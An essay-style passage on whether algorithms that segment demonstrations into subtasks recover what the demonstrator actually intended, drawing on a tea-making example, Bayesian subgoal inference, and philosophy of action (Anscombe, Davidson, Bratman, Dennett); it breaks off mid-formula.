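# Do inferred task decompositions match what demonstrators intended?

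## What a task decomposition says about a demonstrator

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it, instead of from a program that specifies each movement. Long tasks are hard to learn in one piece, so many algorithms first divide the recording into subtasks, each with its own smaller goal. These subtasks sometimes match the steps the person had in mind, but an algorithm can also produce tidy and helpful subtasks without capturing anything the person was trying to do.

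In a fictional 75-second recording, a woman makes a cup of tea at a kitchen counter. The recording leaves out the wait for the kettle. Its length is realistic. In *Effects of Stroke on Ipsilesional End-Effector Kinematics*, Gulde, Hughes and Hermsdörfer (2017) tracked the hand movements of 14 healthy older adults making tea with milk and sugar, who took about 80 seconds on average, also without the heating time.

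| Seconds | What the camera shows |
|---|---|
| 0–14 | She fills the kettle from a jug and switches it on |
| 14–22 | She pours a little hot water into the mug, swirls it and tips it into the sink |
| 22–30 | She puts a teabag in the mug |
| 30–41 | She fills the mug with hot water |
| 41–50 | She lifts the teabag out |
| 50–58 | She adds milk |
| 58–66 | She adds a sugar cube |
| 66–75 | She stirs |

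### The parts of a decomposition

The recording is a *demonstration* of a task. A demonstration can be a video or a sequence of states (where the hand, mug and kettle are) and actions (how the hand moves). The woman is the *demonstrator*; in other studies the demonstrator is a robot or a simulated agent. A *subgoal*, such as having hot water in the mug, is a state or condition that someone pursues on the way to the final goal. A *boundary* is the time when one segment ends and the next begins, such as second 22 in the table. A *label* is a name for a segment, such as "add milk". A *task decomposition* divides the demonstration into segments and gives each one a subgoal or a label.

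Segments can also be *nested*, meaning that one sits inside another. Botvinick and Plaut (2002), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, reproduce a tree with "make a cup of tea" at the top and six steps below it. One of these, "pour tea into cup", splits again into lifting the teapot, moving it to the cup and tilting it. Other analysts divide tea making differently. *Exploiting Three-Dimensional Gaze Tracking for Action Recognition During Bimanual Manipulation* describes an earlier study with four levels, from "make the tea" down to "remove the lid". Gulde and colleagues used a flat list of eight sub-actions, and even then, in most trials, they could not separate switching the kettle on from filling it.

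A *skill*, which some researchers call an *option*, is a learned policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) for one kind of segment, together with a rule for when to stop. Unlike a decomposition, which describes one past performance, a skill can be run again. For example, a robot might use the same pouring skill for the water at second 30 and the milk at second 50.

The *intended decomposition* consists of the subgoals the demonstrator actually pursued, in their order and nesting. Cameras don't record it directly, but there is some reason to think it is real. *We do as we construe* reports that people execute a long stretch of behaviour as one unit when they construe it as one task, so how a person divides up a task seems to affect how they carry it out.

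### From a recording to segments

Algorithms decompose tasks in four broad ways, and many systems combine them. The simplest is to look for changes. For recordings of robot arms, *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) places a boundary wherever the gripper, a door or a drawer opens or closes. In the tea recording, the equivalent boundaries would fall where the hand takes hold of the kettle or lets it go. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses a subtler signal in one stage of its method. It trains a neural network to reconstruct short windows of movement, then proposes a boundary wherever the reconstruction error starts to spike, on the reasoning that a sudden spike probably marks the start of a new skill.

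Another method is to fit a model with hidden skills, searching for the best way to assign every frame to one of a limited number of unlabelled skills. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) penalises an assignment when a frame looks unlike the prototype of its skill, and also when neighbouring frames have different skills, which keeps the labels from switching rapidly. It then reduces each run of identical labels to a single symbol and replaces any recurring pair of symbols with a new one. If sugar follows milk in many tea recordings, "milk, then sugar" becomes a unit one level up, so nobody has to specify the nesting.

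These methods can make strong assumptions about demonstrators. Zhu and colleagues require all recordings of a task to share one typical skill sequence, and they realign any recording that departs from it. Realigning recordings of people making tea would erase real differences between them. The healthy adults whom Gulde and colleagues recorded performed six to ten sub-actions per trial, and the order of those sub-actions grew more variable as the task went on.

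A third family starts from goals. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, assume that the demonstrator plans almost rationally, and ask which list of subgoals would make the observed moves likely. While she pursues subgoal $g_m$, the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s, g_m) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{g_m}(s,a)\big)$$

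where $Q$ is the value of that action to someone heading for $g_m$, counting both rewards and costs, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the best one. The algorithm multiplies the resulting probabilities along the recording and moves on to the next subgoal as soon as she reaches the current one. Detours therefore carry a lot of information. In the warehouse world that Nakahashi and colleagues used, a worker who leaves the shortest path to fetch an item almost certainly wanted that item, while a worker who picks one up on the way may just have been passing.

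Since vision-language models became available (models that take images or video with text and answer in text), researchers have also used them to divide demonstrations into subtasks. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) got poor results when it asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to segment a video in one go. It got better results by first requesting a list of subtasks, given only the task's name and the opening frame, and then showing the video and requesting start and end times. This procedure turned 82 tasks into 146 subtasks. The order matters for intention, because the model writes the list before it has seen the demonstrator move. For the tea recording, the list would reflect how people usually make tea, and it would contain the rinse at second 14 only if the model happened to include one. The approach does scale, as *PDRVLA* (2026) used automatic subtask annotation on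 78 million video frames.

### Prediction, usefulness and intention

Someone who presents a decomposition may be claiming that it predicts behaviour, is useful for learning, or describes what the demonstrator was trying to do. The rinse example shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose the woman rinses her mug every time. She started years ago, when she kept her mugs on an open shelf and they gathered dust. She now keeps them in a cupboard, where they stay clean. She no longer thinks about dust when she rinses, and she would happily drop the habit if someone pointed it out. An algorithm divides her recordings into eight segments, with "mug rinsed" as the second subgoal.

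This decomposition predicts her actions very well. Tomorrow she will switch on the kettle and then rinse the mug. But successful prediction shows little about how she organises the task. In the 2004 version of their paper, Botvinick and Plaut trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from each step to the next, to produce everyday action sequences without a separate component for each subtask. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes a reimplementation that reproduced tea sequences of 20 steps and coffee sequences of 37. An observer could divide those sequences into subtasks and use them to predict the network's actions well, even though the network has no stored subgoals that match them.

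Researchers dispute whether people work like that network. In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice argue that explicit goals and schemas (stored outlines of an action sequence) do play a causal role in behaviour, and their simulations expose difficulties for the network. Even if they are right, *Everyday robotic action* notes that being able to describe an action as a hierarchy need not imply anything about how the actor's mind organises it.

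The eight segments are also useful. A robot that learns from them gains a compact rinsing skill that it could reuse for washing up. Harvey and colleagues report, as a proof of concept, that the hierarchies they discovered made later learning faster and more stable. Their demonstrators were a search program and a pretrained game-playing network, and they derived their reference labels automatically from game events. The result therefore concerns usefulness and does not address what human demonstrators intend.

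Some useful decompositions are not meant to capture what the demonstrator intended. *VOLT* (2026) divides recordings into stretches where a robot may move faster than the human did and stretches where it should keep the human's pace. This would suit the tea recording, since reaching can go faster and pouring should not, but nobody makes tea with those categories in mind. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), a format for software agents groups seven raw actions in a slide editor under three subgoals: select the title, make it bold, and change its size. The demonstrator may well have thought of the task that way, but the format could help the agent even if she had not.

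The decomposition is wrong about what the tea maker was trying to do, because it includes rinsing the mug as a subgoal and the rinse served no aim she had at the time. She did mean to rinse the mug in a weak sense, since if you had asked her mid-swirl what she was doing, she would have answered "rinsing the mug".

Psychologists have a way to test for that difference. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes planned action, which a person chooses by working out its consequences, from habitual action, which persists because it led to reward in the past. The paper illustrates this with a study in which rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats continued. If the woman learns that her mugs are already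 clean and goes on rinsing, she is acting like the extensively trained rats. Habits can also carry people to an end they do not want. Botvinick and Plaut repeat William James's report of absent-minded people who went to their bedroom to dress for dinner but took off one garment after another and got into bed, so an algorithm watching them would have inferred that they wanted to sleep.

### Why helping requires the intention

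If a robot only has to make tea, the mistake just wastes a little water. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective behind observed behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) both note that an imitator doesn't need to recover the demonstrator's true intentions as long as the inferred preferences improve the imitation. But when the purpose is to understand what the person wants, the inferred preferences must match the person's own.

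An assistant that mistakes a habit for a subgoal would reinforce the habit. *The efficacy of a task model approach to ADL rehabilitation* describes CogWatch, a system that helps stroke patients relearn tea making. An experimenter watches a video feed and enters each sub-action, and the system shows the patient her progress and cues her when she makes an error. CogWatch uses a fixed list of eight sub-actions, but a version that learned its list from our tea maker's recordings would include her habit of rinsing the mug. If she forgot to rinse it one morning, the system would register an omission and prompt her to go back.

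Methods that assume near-rational planning are especially prone to this error. The rinse takes eight seconds and brings the tea no closer to being ready, so these methods treat it as a detour and therefore as strong evidence of a subgoal. More recordings make the error worse, because each further rinse raises the probability the algorithm assigns to that subgoal, even though repetition is also how habits form.

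People seem to have the same bias. Gershman and colleagues showed participants an agent who took the same route home either twice or eight times, then opened a shortcut and asked which way the agent would go. After two repetitions, 94% predicted that the agent would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% still did. For comparison, they cite a virtual-maze study in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. They suggest that observers may attribute habits less often than they should, but acknowledge that they did not measure how often real commuters act from habit. If they are right, human annotators will tend to make the same mistake as the algorithm.

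Inferring subgoals correctly leads to better help, at least in simulation. Nakahashi and colleagues had a simulated Helper watch part of a Worker's route, guess which items the Worker needed and fetch one of them. After only a few earlier observations, a Helper using their model did almost as well as one that knew the true subgoals. However, the simulated Workers planned optimally from fixed lists and had no habits that could mislead the Helper.

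A real demonstrator's intentions are harder to infer. The same eight seconds would look identical if the woman liked a warm mug or if she wrongly believed that her mugs were still dusty. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that once false beliefs and biases are possible, a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences, a problem known as non-identifiability. She might also be new to tea making and still working out which steps matter. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation when the person is still learning. Each explanation calls for different help. A good assistant would warm the mug if she likes it warm, tell her that her mugs are clean if she thinks they are dusty, show her that she can skip the step if she is a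 beginner, and let her forget it if it is only a habit.

Evidence about which explanation is right comes from several kinds of research. Philosophers ask whether an action has one correct description, and theorists prove what can be inferred from behaviour alone. Engineers look for the decomposition that compresses the recordings most, test whether boundaries follow motion or goals, compare them with hand-marked boundaries, and try the learned skills on new tasks. Other studies collect ratings of how understandable the skills are, demonstrators' reports, narration and instructions, and labels from vision-language models.

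## Whether an action has one correct description at the level of intention

At second 35 of the tea recording, the woman is tilting the kettle, filling the mug and making tea. She is also emptying the kettle, steaming up the window and moving her shadow across the counter. All six descriptions are true, and an algorithm that labels the segment will usually pick one of them. If nothing determines which one she intended, nobody can say that the algorithm picked correctly. Philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1950s, mostly using examples about poisonings and light switches.

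### The man at the pump

The modern debate began with Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, "Why?" is a request for the person's reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump can explain what caused the movement, but he had no reason for making it. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question.

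Whether someone can reject the question "Why are you doing that?" depends on how the questioner describes the action. In a passage reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak, that it belongs to Smith or that his saw squeaks. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, so a single action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* makes the same point with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

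In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps water into the tank that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source and told him. The people in the house lead a state that is exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has calculated that better leaders will replace them if they die. As the man pumps, his arm muscles contract, chemicals form in his nerve fibres, his shadow makes a shape like a face on some rocks, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what this man is doing.

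Asking "Why?" repeatedly puts some of the descriptions in order. The man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to refill the water supply, and refills the water supply to poison the people inside. Anscombe calls this the A–D order. Each later description gives his intention in doing the thing before it, and the last, poisoning the household, gives his intention in all the rest. The order runs only one way, since he does not poison them in order to move his arm. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, reads her as counting one action here under a series of descriptions. On this reading, we can correctly say either that the man has one intention or that he has several.

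The man isn't intentionally contracting those muscles or tapping out that rhythm, because if you asked him why he was doing either, he would say that he hadn't realised he was.

It is harder to say where the series stops at the top. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) notes that the man hopes for a utopia but doesn't really understand how the deaths would lead to one, so ushering in utopia is not part of what he is doing. Millgram places the last step at the change of government. *God and the Good Life* also includes "saving the lives of hundreds", which depends on what the new leaders do once they have power. People who agree about everything the man does with the handle can therefore still disagree about which of the results are part of what he is doing.

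Some answers to "Why?", such as "no particular reason", accept the question but give no further purpose. In *Anscombe II*, a handout on the book, Holton quotes Anscombe's comparison with a man who is asked how much money is in his pocket and answers "None". The question makes sense even though he has no money. The habitual rinse in the tea recording is similar. By Anscombe's test the woman rinses the mug intentionally, but if you asked her why, she could only say that she always does. The algorithm's label "rinse the mug" is therefore correct, but the link above it wrongly presents the rinse as something she did in order to make tea.

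The test has known counterexamples. Speaks discusses a man who presses hard while writing to make ten carbon copies and can't tell whether he is succeeding. If he succeeds, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was making them. A self-deceived person may act for one reason while sincerely believing that he is acting for another. And a dizzy person may know that she is falling, and why, without falling on purpose. Speaks concludes that the test fails as a definition of intentional action. The counterexamples are less damaging to the test's exclusion of certain descriptions in the pump example, because the man at the pump isn't trying to click out a rhythm, whereas the man with the carbon copies is at least trying to make ten.

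### One act or several

The American philosopher Donald Davidson agreed that an action is intentional only under some descriptions, but he explained this by what causes the action. Ferrero's chapter on Davidson, *Intention*, sets out the early version of the theory, in which a person acts intentionally when two mental states cause the action in the right way: a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. For Davidson, all four phrases describe one event, a movement of the man's finger. The man wants to illuminate the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Neither the desire nor the belief concerns the prowler, so the man does not alert the prowler intentionally.

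In his 1965 essay *Action and Responsibility*, Joel Feinberg had already called this stretching of descriptions the accordion effect. We can squeeze the description of an act down to a movement of the body, or stretch it to include what the movement caused. Frey (2023) stretches a similar example to include waking the dog and moving particles about, and points out that the list has no end. Davidson thought that only actions stretch like this, and he used the effect to separate what people do from what merely happens to them. But the description stretches to unintended effects, such as "alerting the prowler", as readily as to "illuminating the room", so we cannot use the accordion effect alone to determine which of them the man was trying to do.

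In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman argued that flipping the switch and turning on the light are two distinct acts rather than a single event, because different things are true of them. For example, flipping the switch caused the light to go on, but it would be very odd to say that turning on the light caused the light to go on. Goldman arranged the acts in a tree, in which a person performs each higher act by performing a lower one.

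This tree looks much like Anscombe's series. Goldman and Davidson disagree about how many acts there are, but neither thinks that the man alerted the prowler intentionally, and both can say that he turned on the light by flipping the switch. Someone who wants to know what a demonstrator intended can mostly leave open how many acts the demonstrator performed.

The timing of an action is a partial exception. In Davidson's example of a queen who pours poison into a king's ear, he holds that her work is over once she has poured it. The king is still alive then, so Davidson seems committed to saying that she killed him before he died. Anscombe raises a similar puzzle about when exactly the man at the pump poisons the household. If the tea recording included the wait for the kettle, one annotator might end "heat the water" when the woman's hand leaves the switch and another when the water boils.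 Their boundaries would be minutes apart, but they could still agree completely about what she was trying to do.

The pump example also differs from most task decompositions because its four descriptions all cover the same strokes of the handle, whereas the segments of the tea recording follow one another in time. Millgram points out that a wider description can include a narrower one by adding a later effect, as "poisoning the household" does, or by adding other actions that make up a larger whole, as scoring a point is part of winning a game. Adding milk is part of making tea in this second way, and the "Why?" question still works, because "I'm making tea" is a good answer to "Why are you adding milk?".

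Millgram also describes an argument by Michael Thompson that every action has further actions as parts. If Thompson is right, there is no finest decomposition of the tea recording. The eight segments in the table could all be correct, and so could a list that split adding milk into opening the carton, tipping it and putting it down.

### The level people have in mind

Even if several descriptions of an action are correct, the person may be thinking of only one of them. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner built action identification theory around this possibility. To rank descriptions by level, they borrowed a test that fits Goldman's tree. One description is higher than another if it makes sense to say that someone does the first by doing the second. For example, people clean the house by washing the floors, so "cleaning the house" is the higher description.

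In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) state three principles. People steer an action by whichever description is foremost in their minds. They tend to move to a higher description when one is available. If they cannot keep the action going under that description, they drop to a lower one. An inexperienced cook making dinner may have to think about boiling water or even finding the kettle, while a practised cook can keep thinking about dinner. The level of description therefore depends on how skilled the person is and how difficult the action turns out to be.

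A telephone survey about getting married, described by Wegner and colleagues, fits this pattern. A month before the wedding, people tended to describe getting married as expressing their love. The day before, they described it as hiring a photographer and getting a special outfit. A month after the wedding, they again described it at a higher level, but more of them now endorsed "getting problems".

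The survey could not show that thinking about details causes people to adopt a new description, so Wegner and colleagues ran experiments. In one, 40 students who drank coffee every day came to a laboratory for what they believed was a study of coffee's physical effects. Some drank from an ordinary cup. The others drank from a cup fixed on top of a tin can full of rocks, which stood about 20 cm high and weighed half a kilogram. All of the coffee was decaffeinated. The students then filled in a questionnaire that suggested a new description of what they had been doing. Half rated statements that coffee makes them seek stimulation, and the other half rated statements that coffee makes them avoid it. Finally, they listened to music through headphones and set the volume themselves.

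If the awkward cup made students think about the details of drinking, it should also have made them more open to the suggestion. The volume settings fit that prediction. On a scale from 1 to 7, students with the awkward cup set the volume at 5.47 on average after the "seek" questionnaire and at 4.03 after the "avoid" questionnaire. With ordinary cups, the averages were 4.22 and 5.20. That difference was in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant.

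In a separate group of 32 volunteers, the awkward cup did shift descriptions of drinking coffee towards details such as swallowing and away from "promoting my caffeine habit". But the main experiment was small, with 8 to 13 students in each condition, and Wegner and colleagues did not ask those students how they saw their own action before they read the questionnaire. They acknowledge other possible explanations. A heavy, wobbling cup might have distracted people and made them more suggestible.

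If the theory is even roughly right, a demonstrator can change level during a recording. The tea maker might begin by thinking of the whole job as making tea, but if the teabag tears as she lifts it out, she will probably start thinking about catching the leaves with a spoon. A decomposition at one level of detail would miss this change in what was guiding her. A novice's recording might also need finer segments than an expert's, even if their hands moved in much the same way.

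The coffee experiment also suggests that people can pick up a description of their action while they are acting or soon afterwards. This is one reason to be careful with demonstrators' later accounts of their reasons.

### Whether there is a fact to find

The argument so far rests on the assumption that there is some truth about what a person intends. Michael Bratman's account explains what that truth might consist of. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that intentions are mental states distinct from beliefs and desires, and that they form plans. A plan arranges means under ends and shapes what the person does next. Someone who intends to make tea will look for a way to heat water, avoid commitments that would stop her from making it, and not keep reconsidering whether to have coffee.

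Davidson at first denied that intentions were separate mental states, but later changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers since then have also treated intending as a mental state and used it to explain intentional action. Research on everyday mistakes gives some support to the idea that intentions are structured. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined collections of errors in which people did something they had not intended, and proposed that an intention activates a parent schema, which then activates child schemas for the parts of the action.

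A realist of Bratman's kind can accept that a plan is incomplete. Bratman stresses that people settle on an end and leave many of the means for later. When the tea maker reaches for the kettle, her plan may include milk and sugar but not their order. If she then adds the milk first because the carton is closer, an algorithm that reports "add milk, then add sugar" as her planned sequence correctly describes what she did but wrongly implies that she chose the order in advance.

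Anscombe resisted the idea that an intention is something added to behaviour. As Millgram reconstructs one of her arguments, an added intention would have to determine which description of the behaviour was the intentional one. But if it were separate from the behaviour, it could select an absurd description, so that chopping vegetables could count as part of someone's commute. Millgram does not find this convincing, and his reply seems right. A mental state that directs the chopping would have to fit the knife, the board and the vegetables, so it couldn't select just any description. Other philosophers have argued more generally that we cannot build action out of simpler components, as a separate entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Either way, Anscombe does not need a plan stored in the man's head to say that he is poisoning the household and not tapping out a rhythm,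 because the order of his own reasons is enough.

W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett question whether there is always one correct interpretation of what people say or do. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", if the linguist adjusts the translation of other words to match. Quine argues that rival translations could fit everything the speakers say or would be disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them correct. This is a stronger claim than non-identifiability, which still allows one explanation to be the true one.

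Dennett applies a similar idea to beliefs and goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that to have a goal is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing that goal. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he defends the behavioural patterns behind such predictions as real. But he allows that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person, each with some failed predictions, and that no deeper fact would show that one of them had found her real beliefs.

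These arguments would support indeterminacy about subgoals only if the rival interpretations fit everything the demonstrator would do, and one recording shows only a small part of that. For example, a woman who rinses the mug to warm it would treat a hot, dusty mug or a cold, spotless one differently from a woman who rinses to wash off dust. Quine and Dennett can accept that such differences favour one explanation.

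Their doubt is more plausible when the rival descriptions differ only in how they group the steps. Suppose one interpreter says the woman has a single subgoal, "brew the tea", which covers the teabag, the hot water and the wait, and another says she has three subgoals in a row. Both might predict the same reactions to an interruption, a missing teabag or a ringing phone. Bratman could still say that her plan either contains brewing as a unit or does not. Dennett would see nothing further to discover. Neither side has a decisive argument, so a claim that a demonstrator had exactly three subgoals rests on a disputed assumption, while a claim that she was trying to warm the mug usually does not depend on that assumption.

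### From many descriptions to any description

An action can have many correct descriptions, but a decomposition built from them can still be wrong about what the person intended. In the pump example, the man is moving his arm, pumping, refilling the tank and poisoning the household, and all four descriptions are correct at once. He is also clicking out a rhythm, which is just as true and easier for an observer to notice than the poison. A decomposition that listed the rhythm as one of his subgoals would be wrong, because he does not intend to make it.

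Suppose instead that he beat out the rhythm on purpose, to amuse himself. Keeping the beat would still not belong in the series that leads to the poisoning, because he doesn't poison anyone by doing it. A decomposition can therefore go wrong by putting a real purpose in the wrong place.

Effects that a person knows about but does not want are harder cases, because she cannot claim ignorance of them. Ferrero describes an electrician who turns on a light only to show that the circuit works. She knows that the bulb will illuminate the room, but she doesn't care. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* considers a terrorist who plants a bomb to damage property and is sure that it will kill someone. It argues that the terrorist does not intend to kill, because her action would not have failed if everyone had survived. By the same test, the electrician does not intend to illuminate the room,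 because her action would have succeeded if the circuit had worked and the room had stayed dark. Some people reject this test and count whatever a person foresees as part of what she intends.

People can misuse the test. Anscombe imagines that the man at the pump knows about the poison and says he was only doing his job. If that is true, poisoning the household was not one of his purposes. But saying so does not make it true. If he added more poison when the supply ran low, no one should believe that he cared only about his wages.

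These exclusions also apply to the tea recording. A labeller could accept some descriptions of the seconds when the woman fills the mug as intended and reject others.

| Proposed label for seconds 30–41 | Did she intend it? |
|---|---|
| Tilting the kettle | Yes, as a way of filling the mug |
| Filling the mug | Yes |
| Making tea | Yes, with the other steps as further parts |
| Steaming up the window | No, if she hasn't noticed the window |
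| Emptying the kettle | No, because she would not mind if it stayed full |
| Filling the mug in order to tilt the kettle | No, because this reverses means and end |

The first three labels are compatible, so a decomposition can be correct without being the only correct one. Choosing a level narrows the options but doesn't always leave a single answer. She might add the sugar both to sweeten the tea and to finish an open box. Neither purpose is a means to the other, and both explain the movement equally well. There may also be no answer at a very fine level, if her plan wasn't that detailed.

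At best, then, a decomposition correctly selects from a nested set of descriptions and links them in the right direction. Scoring an algorithm against one reference list can therefore be misleading. An algorithm that divides the tea recording into "heat the water", "brew" and "add milk and sugar" would match few of the table's eight segments, yet it might make no mistake about what the woman was trying to do. One that reproduced all eight would get a perfect score even if it misrepresented her intention by placing the rinse under "make tea".

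## What behaviour alone can and cannot settle about subgoals

Even if there is a fact about which subgoals a demonstrator pursued, an algorithm has to infer them from her movements, and a good planner's movements can fit a very large number of explanations.

### Counting the explanations

The tea maker's hand moves in a straight line to the sugar, passing over a spoon. She may have been aiming only for the sugar, or she may have wanted her hand above the spoon first, perhaps to see whether it was clean. Both explanations predict the same straight line.

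The ambiguity arises because every part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. If a shortest path from A to B passes through C, its stretch from A to C must also be as short as possible, since a shorter way to C would make the whole trip shorter. The same reasoning applies to the stretch from C to B, and to the stretch between any other two points on the path. Someone who wanted to reach C and then B, and who took a shortest way to each, could therefore have followed the same path as someone who only wanted to reach B.

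Each of the $n$ intermediate states on the path may or may not have been a subgoal. The path fixes the order in which she reached them, so there are $2^n$ possible lists of subgoals, or $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ for ten states. These range from an empty list, if she was heading only for the destination, to a list of all ten states. Grouping the subgoals under larger ones would add many more explanations.

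If the path is the only shortest one, a perfect planner would follow it under all 1,024 lists, so recording a thousand more trips would not help tell the lists apart. An analyst can choose the list with the shortest description, but that choice reflects the analyst's preference for simplicity, not anything the demonstrator did.

### Detours, repetition and bottlenecks

A detour reduces the number of possible explanations for someone's route. Suppose someone walks past ten marked places in a warehouse, and one of them is at the end of a dead-end aisle. A good planner who did not want to go there would not have entered the aisle, because she would only have to walk out again. That place must therefore be one of her subgoals, which leaves 512 of the 1,024 possible lists of subgoals. The detour gives no information about whether she also meant to visit any of the other nine places.

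How strongly a detour suggests a subgoal depends on how well the observer thinks the walker plans. In Nakahashi and colleagues' formula, the probability of an action falls exponentially as its penalty rises, at a rate that depends on β. Each step has a penalty of 2, so a step in the wrong direction adds 4, because the walker has to undo it. In their experiment they set β to 6, which makes the wrong step $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, times less likely than the best one. For their simulated Helper they set β to 2, which makes it only about 3,000 times less likely. With β at 0.5 the figure would be about 7, and a single short detour could easily be a mistake.

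Repetition can reveal a subgoal even when there are no detours. Suppose that 30 equally short routes lead to a destination and 10 of them pass a certain item. A walker who doesn't care about the item takes each of the 30 routes with probability 1/30, while a walker who wants it takes each of the 10 that pass it with probability 1/10. Each time she takes one of those 10, the evidence favours "she wants the item" over "she doesn't care" by a likelihood ratio of three.

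The factors multiply, so if she makes eight trips and passes the item every time, the likelihood ratio is $3^8 = 6{,}561$. An observer who started with odds of 100 to 1 against the item being a subgoal should now put them at about 66 to 1 in favour. Two trips would be much less convincing, because if ten items each lay on a third of the routes, on average she would pass about one of them on both trips by chance.

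This calculation assumes that the walker chooses a route independently on each trip. If she picked one at random on the first day and has followed it from habit ever since, she made only one choice in the eight trips, and the likelihood ratio is still 3.

The share of routes that pass the item also matters. If half of them do, eight trips give a ratio of 256, and if two thirds do, the ratio is about 26. If every route passes the item, as with a doorway everyone has to use, the ratio stays at 1 after any number of trips, so the trips never add support for the item as a subgoal.

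In the tea recording, every way of making tea in that kitchen involves getting hot water into the mug, so the demonstrator's choice of route can never support "hot water in the mug" as a subgoal. Yet it is one of the clearest examples of something she meant to bring about. A ratio of 1 doesn't count against the subgoal either, but an algorithm that includes this subgoal must be relying on something other than her choices. To get evidence from her behaviour, someone would have to change the kitchen. If a flask of ready-made tea were on the counter and she still poured hot water over a teabag, her choice would suggest that she cared about brewing the tea herself.

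### How observers weigh the evidence

Nakahashi and colleagues tested whether people weigh detours and coincidences in roughly this way. Their 29 participants, all adults in the United States, saw a warehouse with nine items in three rows and three delivery destinations. Each job had one or two lists of items, and the worker received one of them for each delivery. A list had one to three items, at most one from each row. The rules also encouraged workers to pick up extra items only if this did not lengthen the trip.

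After practising on an example job, the participants saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs. They had to infer how many lists each job had and which items were on them. In some jobs the worker had to leave the shortest path to reach an item, and in others every path was as short as possible.

The model also infers the number of lists. It starts by giving each path its own list, then reassigns paths and revises lists over 5,000 rounds. A path is more likely to join a list that many other paths use, but it can also start a new one. At the experiment's settings, the prior weight on a new list is only about 0.2% for one path among eight, so the model adds a list only when the existing ones explain a path badly.

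Nakahashi and colleagues compared the model's probability for each list with the share of participants who chose it, and did the same for three simpler models.

| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian subgoal model | Assumes near-rational planning and pools the eight paths | 0.973 |
| Independent | Makes the same planning assumption but treats each path separately | 0.644 |
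| Copy | Takes the longest list that each path could contain | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Scores a list by the share of paths that pass all its items | 0.267 |

In one job, every path bent towards item 5 but also passed other items. Participants and the Bayesian model both inferred a single list containing only item 5, while the simpler models added lists that weren't needed to explain the paths. In another job, no path took a detour, but participants and the Bayesian model still found both lists, one with item 1 and the other with item 3, because the paths passed those items too often for coincidence.

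The comparison with the simpler models is more informative than the correlation of 0.973. The rules allow 63 lists for each job, and many are easy to reject, which can raise a correlation. But the simpler models did much worse on the same lists. The Independent model differs from the Bayesian one only in not pooling the paths, so the gap between them suggests that people combine evidence across demonstrations.

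The experiment tests what observers infer, but it cannot show whether they would be right about a real demonstrator. The researchers wrote the item lists themselves, and the rules they taught participants match the model's assumptions. A real worker who went past item 5 every day out of habit would probably mislead both the participants and the model. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need evidence of demonstrators' actual subgoals, such as the demonstrators' own reports.

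The experiment also leaves out the order of the subgoals. In the model, workers can move up, left or right but never down, so they have to reach the rows in a fixed sequence. Nakahashi and colleagues describe their scenarios as extremely simplistic compared with real human behaviour.

### What remains after unlimited observation

Some of the ambiguity might disappear with more than eight paths. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) worked out how much an observer could learn about the stages of a task from complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour. Their agent follows a reward machine, a finite-state machine that records which stage, or node, of a task the agent has reached and gives reward accordingly.

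In the patrol task, an agent moves around a grid of 16 cells divided into four rooms and has to visit the rooms in the order A, B, C, D. It occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell. The agent knows which stage it has reached. The observer sees the agent's position and the room's label but not the stage or the reward.

Shehab and colleagues summarise what the observer can know in a *prefix tree policy*. For each position $s$ and each sequence of labels $\sigma$ that the agent could have passed through so far, it gives the probability of each action $a$:

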